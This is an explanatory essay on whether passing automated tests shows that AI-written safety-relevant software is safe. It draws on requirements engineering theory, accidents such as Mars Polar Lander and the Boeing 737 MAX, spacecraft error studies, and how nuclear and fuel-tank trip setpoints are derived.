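# Whether automated tests capture domain requirements in AI-generated safety-relevant software

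## The question and the terms it needs

An automated test is a small program that runs another program on a given input and compares the outcome with an expected result. If the two match, the test passes. Developers build up hundreds or thousands of these tests and rerun them all after each change, which takes little effort and catches many mistakes.

Safety-relevant software is software whose wrong behaviour can contribute to injury, death or serious damage, such as the code in an infusion pump or the code that shuts down an overheating reactor. AI models now write some of this software and often its tests too, so what a passed test proves matters more than it used to. A program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing in use. One possible reason is that its limits depend on knowledge that a chemist or a nurse has, but that is missing from both the code and the description of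 what it should do. Developers disagree about how serious this gap is, and about whether better tests or more capable models can close it.

### Requirements, specifications and tests

A requirement is a condition that must hold in the world, for example "the vessel must never exceed 130 °C". A specification states what the software must do with its inputs and outputs to meet the requirement, for example "close a valve when the temperature reading reaches a certain value". That value is a threshold, a number at which the software's behaviour changes. Deriving the specification from the requirement depends on domain assumptions, which are facts about the world such as how fast the vessel heats. A threshold's rationale is the set of reasons for choosing it over other values.

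In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote for a software engineering conference, Shaw (2026) assigns needs and requirements to "the world" and specifications and code to "the machine". The hard part, in Shaw's account, is showing that the specification faithfully represents the requirement, because that takes an understanding of both the world and the machine. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the software against its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished product serve the real need. Software can do well on verification and badly on validation.

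The function below is an invented example. It determines whether to close a valve and shut down a chemical reactor.

```python
def should_close_valve(temp_c, trip_inhibited, button_pressed):
    return (temp_c >= 110 and not trip_inhibited) or button_pressed
```

Plant engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, and staff can inhibit it, for instance while they service a sensor. So the valve closes if the temperature is at or above 110 °C and nobody has inhibited the trip, or if an operator presses the button. Four tests might look like this:

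| Temperature | Trip inhibited | Button pressed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 °C | no | no | valve stays open |
| 110 °C | no | no | valve closes |
| 110 °C | yes | no | valve stays open |
| 20 °C | no | yes | valve closes |

The last column is the test oracle, whatever determines whether a test's result is right. Usually, as here, it is an expected value that somebody wrote into the test.

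Developers can judge a set of tests by code coverage or by mutation testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise, and some kinds are much stricter than others. Mark Seemann's *critiquing tests* (2026) treats high coverage as the minimum to expect from tests that a language model wrote, and "not much of a quality measure". Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small artificial changes to the program, one at a time, and counts how many cause a test to fail. In the shutdown function, replacing "at or above" with "above" makes the second test fail, and replacing 110 with 109 makes the first test fail. A change that causes no failure points to behaviour that the tests don't check.

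### Agents that write the code and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code in a loop with tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use such agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 65 (32%) worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, which shows that it is no longer rare for developers to use agents and work on such systems. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample, so the 32% describes only these respondents. The survey also does not show how much of the safety-critical code came from an agent.

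Respondents most often gave their agents high autonomy in testing (53%), ahead of documentation and well ahead of planning. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents produce. But 63% said they still compared the output with requirements, and 38% said they relied on automated tests or checks that run automatically when code is merged.

Automotive suppliers have begun to use AI coding tools in production. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant used on active safety-critical C and C++ projects at the supplier AUMOVIO. Developers there used the assistant's "verify" function more than any other, often on code they had written themselves, and did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its good scores.

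When one model writes both a program and its tests, the tests lose some of their independence. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a set-up in which a language model generates both from a single specification. The program is checked against the specification twice, directly on its structure and indirectly when the tests run. The tests get only the structural check, although they are the oracle for the program's behaviour. The paper acknowledges this gap in coverage and proposes deriving the tests mechanically from the specification. The expected results would then not depend on a model, provided that the specification states them precisely enough.

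### Confidence in code nobody reads

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for human readers, announced on X on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints" such as unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), tests in a structured plain-language format called Gherkin, quality metrics, coverage targets and mutation testing. Code that met these constraints gave him "very high confidence". According to *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), a blog post that takes Martin's side, the announcement split programmers on X between those who insisted on reading every line and those who thought reading code had become a waste of time.

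Martin's position is stronger than it first sounds, because code review is less reliable than programmers like to admit. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the announcement and reports an immediate objection that no one could know the code is correct without reading it, then withdraws the objection as a knee-jerk reaction. Code review is one of the more effective ways to find bugs, but reviewers have always missed some, and they may miss more when a machine wrote the code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, which makes people more likely to accept its wrong suggestions and less likely to notice what it left out. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, drops his earlier advice to review every generated line. He writes that every change still needs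 some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is no longer the only form of review, or always the best.

Automated tests give the same verdict however often they are run, whereas people reading code get tired. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) has agents derive test cases from a written specification before any code exists, including as many edge cases as they can find. The agents then turn these cases into a script that runs without a language model, so the verdict cannot be hallucinated. Mutation testing adds a check on the tests themselves. Seemann, borrowing a comparison with self-driving cars, argues that a process run by language models does not have to be perfect, only better than one run by people. He sees no inherent barrier to this, but does not claim that such a process is already better.

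*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that in a later post, on 19 August, Martin described controlling his agents as hard, focused work and said that he "barely" looked at the code. By mid-September he had retreated from the constraints. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines a harness as everything in an AI agent except the model itself, and Martin's consisted of the checks he had built around his agents. He had shifted his confidence from the checks to the agents without going back to reading the code, so what the models know matters even more. This is one experienced programmer's testimony about software in general, and Fowler complains that the posts are "frustratingly light on detail".

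Seemann argues that even with a lower defect rate, some of the remaining defects will be serious enough to lose a spacecraft or give a patient a fatal dose of radiation. A court cannot send a language model to prison, so it will look for the person who approved the release. That person needs grounds for approving it, and if nobody has read the code, those grounds are mostly the tests.

### The argument that tests miss what matters

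People who hold the opposing view accept that tests are exact and can be run as often as needed, but they object to what the tests compare the code with. *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You* (2026) quotes Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of Forestwalk: "Tests verify that code does what it did before." Cooper adds that whether that was the right thing to do is a separate question.

Shaw goes further, arguing that most techniques for gaining confidence in software deal with code specifications and not with the requirements of the whole system, "let alone the system's fitness for its purpose". Much of what guides an expert's judgment is never written down. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical company that had just built a central control room, with data from the whole plant on its screens, and was getting less control from it than expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble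 from a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked the floor, which they no longer did once they worked in the control room. A language model is in much the same position, because it learns from what Shaw calls the "digital shadow" of the world, the part that left a record.

Put as a numbered argument, the view runs:

1. Automated tests compare the software's behaviour with expectations that somebody, or some model, has stated.
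2. Whether the software is safe depends on domain assumptions and on the rationale for its thresholds.
3. Some of these assumptions and reasons are not stated anywhere that the developer or the model can read.
4. AI models cannot reliably supply what is missing.
5. So passing tests do not show that the software is safe.

The premises need different kinds of evidence, and the following sections examine them in turn. The first three would apply just as well to code that people write, and only the fourth is about AI.

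The shutdown function illustrates the first premise. Suppose the specification had mistakenly said 120 °C instead of 110 °C, and an agent had written both the function and its tests from that document, with every temperature in the table ten degrees higher. All four tests would pass, and coverage would be identical. The mutation score would also be the same, because the tests would detect changes to the 120 °C threshold as reliably as they now detect changes to the 110 °C one. Someone would need some knowledge of the reactor to notice the error.

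Why the knowledge is missing matters for the third premise. Some of it is merely unwritten. An engineer could state it in a minute, but nobody asked, or someone answered in a meeting and nobody recorded it. Some is tacit in the strict sense, like the operators' sense of smell, and the people who use it may be unable to put it into words. Unwritten knowledge can be written down, but that may be impossible for tacit knowledge, so the argument is much harder to answer if the knowledge that safety depends on is mostly tacit.

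The fourth premise is the most likely to stop holding, since models keep improving. *PRAXIS* (2026) reports that a coding agent running DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025, solved only 19.1% of the tasks in a benchmark of domain-specific programming at the first attempt. Among other things, the agent lacked knowledge that developers pick up over long work on a project and that is hard for an agent to get from the files, and it could not identify what it was missing. The paper calls this "tacit knowledge", using the term more broadly than its strict sense. A better model might well need less help with such tasks.

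*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small programs with planted bugs. A Claude model caught all five familiar bugs in every run. Five other bugs depended on conventions of a particular field. Reviewers from four model families looked for these without a specification, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. For one bug, a reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting in all five runs, missed that the function used the wrong interpolation method, and declared the code correct. Tests written in advance caught every bug, but they were aimed at exactly those defects, so the result is weak evidence about tests written without knowing where the bug is. The range of detection rates is more informative because some models could evidently apply some of the field's conventions without a specification, which is a reason to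 read "reliably" in the fourth premise with care.

Even if the conclusion is right, software that passes its tests may be safe, and the tests may still be useful evidence. Bouchery could accept most of the conclusion. He grants that a verdict is "only as good as the test" and compares the agent to a competent subcontractor who does not know the business and fills every gap in the specification by guessing. He is betting that a careful author can leave few gaps that matter. Shaw thinks specifications of real systems are often incomplete, and that a system's fitness for its purpose often depends on context they leave out.

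## How software can meet its specification and still be unsafe

Software engineers knew long before language models wrote code that a program could meet its specification exactly and still cause an accident. People wrote all the software in the accidents and error counts that follow. The usual explanation starts from the distinction between the world and the machine, which Shaw took from the British software engineer Michael Jackson.

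### The world and the machine

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The machine is the computer with its control program. The environment is the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect, including the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Customers want an effect in the environment, which is that the lift comes to a floor when somebody presses the button for it. They can say this without mentioning the computer.

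The computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor. It cannot directly measure the car's position or speed. To bring the car level with a floor, the program must rely on facts about the equipment, and Jackson lists several. A floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. If the motor stops while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches before stopping.

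With these facts, the program is easy to write. It starts the motor, waits for the sensor to come on and switches the motor off. At that moment the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. It coasts for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below it.

Jackson insists on separating statements about how the environment is from statements about how the customer wants it to be, because the two can be worded identically. "The doors stay shut while the car is moving" may describe what a mechanical lock already does, or it may be a requirement for the program. If the customer means it as a requirement and the programmers read it as a fact, nobody will ensure that the doors stay shut.

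Pamela Zave and Jackson put the relationship into a formula in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", also from 1997:

**K, S ⊢ R**

R stands for the requirements, S for the specification and K for the domain assumptions. The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. So the requirements hold if the environment matches K and the machine satisfies S. Jackson's article uses E, for environment, where the joint paper uses K. In the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes from the joint paper, "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" are synonyms, but "assumption" is the safer term because K can be false.

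Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for regarding the work on requirements as finished. There must be a proof that the requirements (R) follow from the domain knowledge (K) and the specification (S). There must also be a proof that K and S do not contradict each other, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a self-contradictory specification would "satisfy" every requirement. For K itself, somebody must have validated each statement as true of the environment, and the paper explains "validated" as "checked informally". Even this very formal account therefore does not require a proof that K is true.

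K can't be left out either. Jureta shows that without K, the specification would have to guarantee the requirements by itself, and designers could write it without looking at the environment. But a lift program, for example, can't guarantee by itself that the car stops level with a floor.

### Why passing tests leave the assumptions unexamined

Suppose a team tests the lift program far more thoroughly than anyone could in practice, with every possible sequence of inputs. The reasoning from these tests to a safe lift has four steps:

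1. Each test supplies sensor signals and records the program's commands to the motor. The expected result comes from S, for example "when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off".
2. Every test passes, so the program satisfies S.
3. S leads to R only with the help of K, which includes the statement that the car coasts for 8 inches.
4. If K is true, the car stops level with the floor.

The tests support the second step but not the fourth. Suppose a worn brake lets the car coast for 14 inches, so that it stops almost six inches above the floor and passengers trip as they step out. If the team reruns the tests, the inputs and commands will be the same and every test will pass again. The results therefore can't show whether the brake is worn. Higher coverage or a better mutation score would not help here or with the mistaken shutdown temperature in the earlier example.

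A missing assumption is harder to catch than a false one. A lift mechanic who reads in the document that the car coasts for 8 inches can object if that is wrong, but has no statement to check if nobody noticed that the design depends on the coasting distance.

This limitation is partly deliberate. Jackson wants a specification to contain enough for a programmer to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". Programmers can then reason about their code without studying lifts, and lift engineers can reason about lifts without reading code. This division of labour is sensible, but a test suite built from the specification contains only the knowledge of lifts that somebody put into the specification.

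The missing fact may also concern something an engineer has no obvious reason to look into. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't sense what the driver wants, so the specification requires it to release the brake when engine speed rises. This assumes that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press it only when they want to move. But starting the air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release while the driver is sitting in a parked car, even though the program meets its specification.

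Van Lamsweerde sorts domain assumptions by how far one can trust them. Some rest on natural laws. Others are hypotheses about conditions of use, such as that nobody will use the handbrake below −50 degrees, or expectations about what people will do, which the machine cannot enforce. Even an assumption that resembles a law of nature can have exceptions. An Airbus A320 had a serious landing accident in the rain at Warsaw, and Van Lamsweerde suggests that its braking logic may have depended on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway, which may not hold on a film of water.

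### Two readings of "controlled variables"

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety. She defines reliability as the probability that something behaves as specified over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A system can have either without the other. Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for cases in which the parts of a system meet their specifications but cause harm through the way they work together.

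One of Leveson's examples, originally from the British chemical safety engineer Trevor Kletz, is a batch reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm.

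One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left its outputs unchanged, as instructed. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

The instruction can be read in two ways. A process engineer would normally take "controlled variable" to mean a quantity the plant has to keep within bounds, which here is the temperature. Holding the temperature steady would have meant giving the reactor more water. A programmer would naturally take the term to mean something the program controls, which here is the valve settings, and the program followed this reading.

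In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was that the reactor must not overheat, and the specification (S) was to freeze the outputs and sound an alarm on any fault. Meeting S would satisfy R only if frozen outputs kept the plant in a safe state. They do while the reaction is steady, but not in the minutes after catalyst is added. A test based on the programmers' reading would have sent a fault signal, checked that no output changed, and passed. Even a test that simulated the exact moment of the accident would have passed, because its expected result would have been the same.

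Leveson stresses that no component failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Any chemical engineer at the plant could have told the programmers that a reactor needs more cooling after it receives catalyst, but the engineers had no sign from the wording of the instruction that the programmers understood it differently.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, and an independent team led by the former aerospace executive Thomas Young reported on the loss in March 2000. Both concluded that the most probable cause was a false touchdown signal. They inferred this from the design and from ground tests because the craft sent no data during its descent.

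The lander's three legs unfolded high above the surface, while it was still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg was meant to detect contact with the ground, and the software would then shut down the descent engines. But the jolt of unfolding could also trigger a sensor. Ground tests of the legs had produced such false signals. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and accepted any signal that appeared in two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals lasted that long.

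The software read the sensors throughout the descent and stored any touchdown signal it accepted. At 40 metres above the surface, it began to act on the stored result. If a false signal from the unfolding legs was still in memory, the software would have shut down the engines at once. The review board calculated that the lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

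The requirement (R) was that the engines must run until the lander was on the ground. The specification (S) was, in effect, that the software should shut them down below 40 metres if any working sensor had signalled contact in two consecutive readings. The domain assumption (K) was that such a signal meant a leg had touched the ground.

K was false, and some of the hardware engineers had data showing this. As a safeguard, the system-level requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface. According to the review board, this was partly to protect the landing from brief false signals. But the requirements did not state that purpose, and the more detailed software requirements did not mention false signals or clearing them from memory. The programmers wrote software that delayed the decision to shut down the engines, as required, but kept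 the old signal.

A system test of the legs and software together could have caught the error, but the touchdown sensors were miswired because of a design mistake, so the false signals did not appear. Engineers later corrected the wiring but did not repeat the leg deployment. Tests derived from the software requirements alone were unlikely to reveal the problem, because a tester working from them would have had no reason to send a false signal during the descent.

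The two levels of requirements also leave room for disagreement about what kind of error this was. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that the legs and the software performed correctly, as specified in their requirements. The review board thought that the software failed to ignore early signals as intended. Both descriptions can be right, because the program matched the software requirements, but these did not include the intention behind the system requirements. Whether a program "meets its specification" can therefore depend on which document one calls the specification.

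### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty reading indicated that the nose was too high.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was already large. Too large an angle can make the wings lose lift. MCAS countered the engines' effect by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

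Boeing at first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only when both the angle of attack and the load from turning or pulling up were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the load condition. MCAS now took the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Each time the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switch on the control wheel, MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

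R is taken here to be that MCAS must never push the aircraft into a dive from which the crew cannot recover. S was to move the stabiliser nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, whenever the sensor reported a high angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The design depended on the assumption that either the sensor's reading would be roughly right or the pilots would recognise a wrong movement and counter it in time.

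The first assumption failed on the Indonesian flight because the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so safety then depended on the pilots' response. The final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee (2020) states that federal guidance allowed the assumption that a crew would respond within four seconds. It also states that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against the assumption years before the first crash.

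Boeing had tested the assumption, but under unrealistically easy conditions. According to a 2019 safety report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator sessions moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A real fault of this kind also shakes the control column and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of the two aircraft therefore faced several problems at once and had to work out which mattered, while the test pilots had only one to recognise.

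Indonesia's accident investigators listed the assumptions about pilots' responses among the factors that contributed to the first crash. They noted that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. In the reactor and Mars lander cases, the crucial assumption was missing or tacit, whereas for MCAS, Boeing had written it down and a regulator's guidance supported it. Recording domain assumptions lets people challenge them, but somebody still has to do so. Van Lamsweerde would call the assumption about pilots an expectation, since no software can make a pilot react within four seconds.

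Before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed what MCAS was supposed to do, which indicates that the fault lay in the specification. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The new software would fail tests written for the old specification, because its safer behaviour does not match the results those tests expect.

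### How often the requirements are at fault

A few accidents can't show how common the problem is, because accidents attract attention partly for being unusual. In 1993, Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, 134 on Voyager and 253 on Galileo. Lutz classed 197 of the errors as safety-related.

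Only three of the 197 were coding errors confined to a single module. Most of the others were errors of function, where the software did the wrong thing, or errors at the interface between the software and the rest of the spacecraft. Lutz found that the main cause of the safety-related errors of function was that developers had not recognised or had not understood a requirement. This accounted for 62% of such errors on Voyager and 79% on Galileo. The most common cause of the safety-related interface errors was a misunderstanding of how the hardware behaved, which is a mistake in K.

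A smaller group of errors in Lutz's data involved conditions or limits, such as thresholds, and usually consisted of just a wrong value. Nearly three-quarters of these errors were safety-related. Lutz observed that people overlook how difficult it is to choose the right value because it is so easy to change.

These figures support the view that dangerous errors come mostly from misunderstandings about what the software should do. But engineers found all 387 errors before launch, by testing the software together with other parts of the spacecraft, so the study is also some evidence that tests can find errors in requirements. The data covers only the errors left at a late stage of testing, and simple coding errors may be scarce in it because programmers had already removed them in earlier checks.

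In a later study, in 2004, Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski analysed nearly 200 safety-critical anomalies that had occurred on seven spacecraft in flight. Many came from rare events, ageing hardware or trouble sending data to or from the craft. The anomalies often revealed requirements that the spacecraft had to meet to work reliably but that nobody had identified before launch. This study bears more directly on this section's claim than the earlier one, because the software had already been through a space mission's full test programme.

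Evidence from industrial plants points the same way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for safety at work, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems in *Out of Control*, which first appeared in 1995. It assigned each incident to the stage at which its primary cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 7 | 21% |
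| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Specification errors caused three times as many of these incidents as design and implementation errors. But the sample is small and covers whole control systems, including wiring and hardware, so the shares are at best a rough guide for software. Assigning one primary cause to each incident also takes judgment. The Mars lander loss, for example, could be classed as a specification error or an implementation error, depending on whether one follows Leveson or the review board.

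None of these studies measured how often software that passes its tests is unsafe. That would require counting all the systems whose assumptions were true, and nobody investigates those. The studies do show that among the dangerous errors people found, misunderstood requirements were common and plain coding errors were rare, at least in spacecraft.

### Whether testing is to blame

One objection is that these failures are not the fault of testing, because the tests compared each program with its specification, as they were meant to. Jackson says that such failures are "properly attributed to errors in the engineering of the system requirements". On this view, more or different tests would not have addressed the cause; the reactor's chemical engineers and programmers needed to communicate better, and the Mars lander needed a complete set of software requirements.

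This objection is mostly right about who made the mistake, but the person who has to approve a release needs to know what the passed tests are evidence of. The tests would have passed whether the requirements work was good or bad, so they can't help that person tell which it was. If anything, the objection amounts to the claim that passing tests do not establish safety, and that doing so takes evidence that K is true and that S follows from R.

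Careful requirements work makes a false or missing assumption less likely, but an engineer can never prove that the list of assumptions is complete. Jackson explains that a computer is built so that a formal description of it can be relied on, whereas any general statement about the physical world "may be subject to an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases". An engineer who has ruled out air conditioning and worn brakes may still have missed another exception.

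Not all tests take their expected results from the specification, and the objection is stronger against anyone who writes as if they do. Safety standards call for validation as well as verification, and a test can run the whole system on real equipment and check it against a real-world requirement. Such a test can expose a false K. For example, a lift car with worn brakes will stop above the floor whatever the specification says about coasting. The leg deployment test would probably have exposed the false touchdown signal before launch if the sensors had been wired correctly.

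Replacing the real equipment with a simulation makes such tests cheaper and safer, but it reintroduces the assumptions, because somebody has to decide what the simulation includes. Boeing's sessions had real pilots and a realistic cockpit, and they tested the assumption that later failed, but they left out the alarms.

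## What lies behind a safety threshold

Changing a threshold in a program takes a few seconds, so people overlook how hard it is to choose the right value, as Lutz observed of the spacecraft errors. Industries with long experience of automatic shutdowns have written methods for choosing one, and these cover much that the number in the code doesn't record.

### From safety limit to setpoint

In nuclear engineering, a setpoint is the value at which protective equipment acts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to choose one in a 2016 guide to designing control systems for nuclear plants. Engineers start from the safety limit, within which analysts have shown the plant to be safe. They must leave a margin between the setpoint and that limit because the equipment needs time to act, conditions can get worse in the meantime, and every instrument has some error.

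So the guide adds an analytical limit, which the plant reaches before the safety limit. If protective action starts before the plant reaches the analytical limit, it will stay within the safety limit. The gap between the two limits allows for instrument response time and the different ways an accident could develop. A further gap, between the setpoint and the analytical limit, allows for measurement error, biases from calibration and installation, and a safety margin. The setpoint must also stay clear of the normal operating range, or the plant would shut down when nothing was wrong.

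In the United States, federal rules require nuclear plants to set automatic protective actions to start early enough to correct a problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA) as one way to comply. Under this standard, the allowance for each random error must be wide enough to cover 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Engineers who have too little data for such an estimate must choose a value large enough to bound the error and document why they chose it.

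Even with good data, the calculation takes judgment. The NRC gives the example of a pressure or temperature transmitter whose manufacturer says it may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months, in a plant that recalibrates it every 24 months. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives 1%. But if the drift in each period is random and independent of the others, engineers can take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 0.5%. The right method depends on whether this type of transmitter drifts steadily in one direction or randomly, which the data sheet alone doesn't show. NRC staff and outside parties have discussed the question in the past.

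The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) gives insufficient margin for error as the most common reason setpoints drifted out of compliance. Some plants had chosen a setpoint equal to the limit in their licence documents, with no apparent margin.

Software removes one of these sources of error, because a digital system stores the setpoint as a number that doesn't drift. An earlier draft of the American guidance, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), distinguishes the setpoint from the "trippoint", the true temperature or pressure at which the equipment acts during operation. The trippoint still varies because the sensor has errors, and nobody can know it exactly. A unit test that feeds 110 into the shutdown function checks the stored number, but not how hot the reactor is when the sensor reports 110.

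### Three fuel tanks

Nuclear calculations have many terms, but the same reasoning can fit on one page. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot north of London and the vapour exploded. The fire burned for several days. Courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the Health and Safety Executive's web page *Buncefield response*. In 2009, the Process Safety Leadership Group, in which industry and trade unions worked with the regulators, published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Ramsden (2010), in *Buncefield Process Safety Report*, judged that the group's recommendations had in effect become best practice for the British fuel storage industry.

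An appendix works out the settings for three tanks. One has walls 20 metres high and holds 10,000 cubic metres, or 500 per metre of height. Fuel arrives at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. The flow takes up to two minutes to stop after the trip, so another 40 cubic metres can enter. That would raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the trip is set at 19.92 metres. The appendix describes this 8-centimetre margin as a bare minimum, to which engineers may need to add an allowance for surges or for fuel that expands as it warms.

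Another tank has the same dimensions and filling rate, but a roof floats on the fuel inside it. The roof would strike a structural bar when the fuel reached 19.5 metres, so the trip has to be at 19.42 metres. If a programmer or a coding agent reused the first tank's software and tests, every test would pass, but the roof would hit the bar while the fuel was still 42 centimetres below the trip level.

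The remaining tank has no automatic trip, so people have to stop the flow when an alarm sounds. Its owner timed their response in emergency exercises and adopted a cautious figure of ten minutes for all its tanks. The level rises about 40 centimetres in that time, and the alarm is that far below the tank's overfill level. The company recorded the ten minutes in its tank documents and committed to reviewing the figure after any relevant change.

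Elsewhere the leadership group warns that teams often think the right response to an alarm is obvious and assume it takes almost no time. Teams should consider inexperienced operators, and experienced ones who have never seen that alarm. Boeing made this kind of assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS.

### Where 110 °C comes from

The threshold in the shutdown function needs a similar calculation. The figures, like the reactor, are fictional. The reactor vessel must never exceed 130 °C. After the trip, the contents can go on heating by up to 2 °C per second for 8 seconds, while the valve closes and the reaction dies down. The sensor may read up to 3 °C too low, and the engineers want a margin of 1 °C.

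| Step | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Limit for the vessel | 130 °C |
| Heating after the trip (2 °C per second for 8 seconds) | −16 °C |
| Highest true temperature at which the shutdown may begin | 114 °C |
| Sensor error | −3 °C |
| Margin | −1 °C |
| **Threshold** | **110 °C** |

In the IAEA's terms, 130 °C is the safety limit, 114 °C is the analytical limit and 110 °C is the setpoint. At worst, the sensor reads 110 °C when the contents are at 113 °C, and the contents then heat up by another 16 °C to 129 °C.

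With the mistaken threshold of 120 °C from the earlier example, the contents could reach 120 + 3 + 16 = 139 °C, nine degrees over the limit. Someone who knows about the 130 °C limit but not about the heating after the trip might still think 120 °C is cautious.

Only the "110" from all this reaches the code, and nobody can work out the rest from it. Another reactor might have a limit of 118 °C and heat by only half a degree per second. Over 8 seconds that adds 4 °C, so with the same sensor and margin its threshold would also be 110 °C. The two programs and their tests would be identical.

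The difference matters when equipment changes. If a technician at each plant fits a new valve and the heating now continues for 10 seconds, the slow reactor can just reach its limit of 118 °C, but the fast one can reach 133 °C, three degrees above its limit. The developers may not hear about the new valve, since the software works with it unchanged.

### Where the reasons are kept

Suppose the plant's managers ask a coding agent to reduce needless shutdowns. An obvious way is to raise the threshold from 110 °C to, say, 115 °C, which would let the vessel reach 134 °C. The agent's chance of noticing the danger depends on where the reason for the 110 °C threshold is kept.

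| Where the rationale is | Example |
|---|---|
| Written and linked to the code | A comment beside the number identifies the calculation, and the agent can open it |
| Written elsewhere | The calculation is in the plant's safety file, but nothing in the code refers to it |
| Known to someone but unwritten | An engineer timed the shutdown at eight seconds and remembers the result |
| Tacit in the strict sense | An operator can tell that a batch is about to overheat, but not how |

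With a link to the calculation, the agent or a reviewer can redo it, provided they follow the link and the calculation is up to date. Engineers have several techniques for recording rationale this way.

A rationale in a separate document is easier to miss, and the documents can become inconsistent. When American nuclear plants set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they found conflicts between the values in their calibration procedures and the results of their engineering calculations. The people who wrote the procedures had documents to work from, but the NRC attributes the conflicts partly to a poor understanding of how the measured setpoint related to the values in the licence documents.

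At Buncefield, a supplier did not pass on what it knew about a safety switch. The switch, which was independent, should have stopped the flow into a tank when the fuel got too high. According to the official report *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier could have explained this in one sentence, but had not made it clear to the contractor who installed the switch or to the site's operator. Nobody fitted the padlock, and the switch did not work on the night of the accident.

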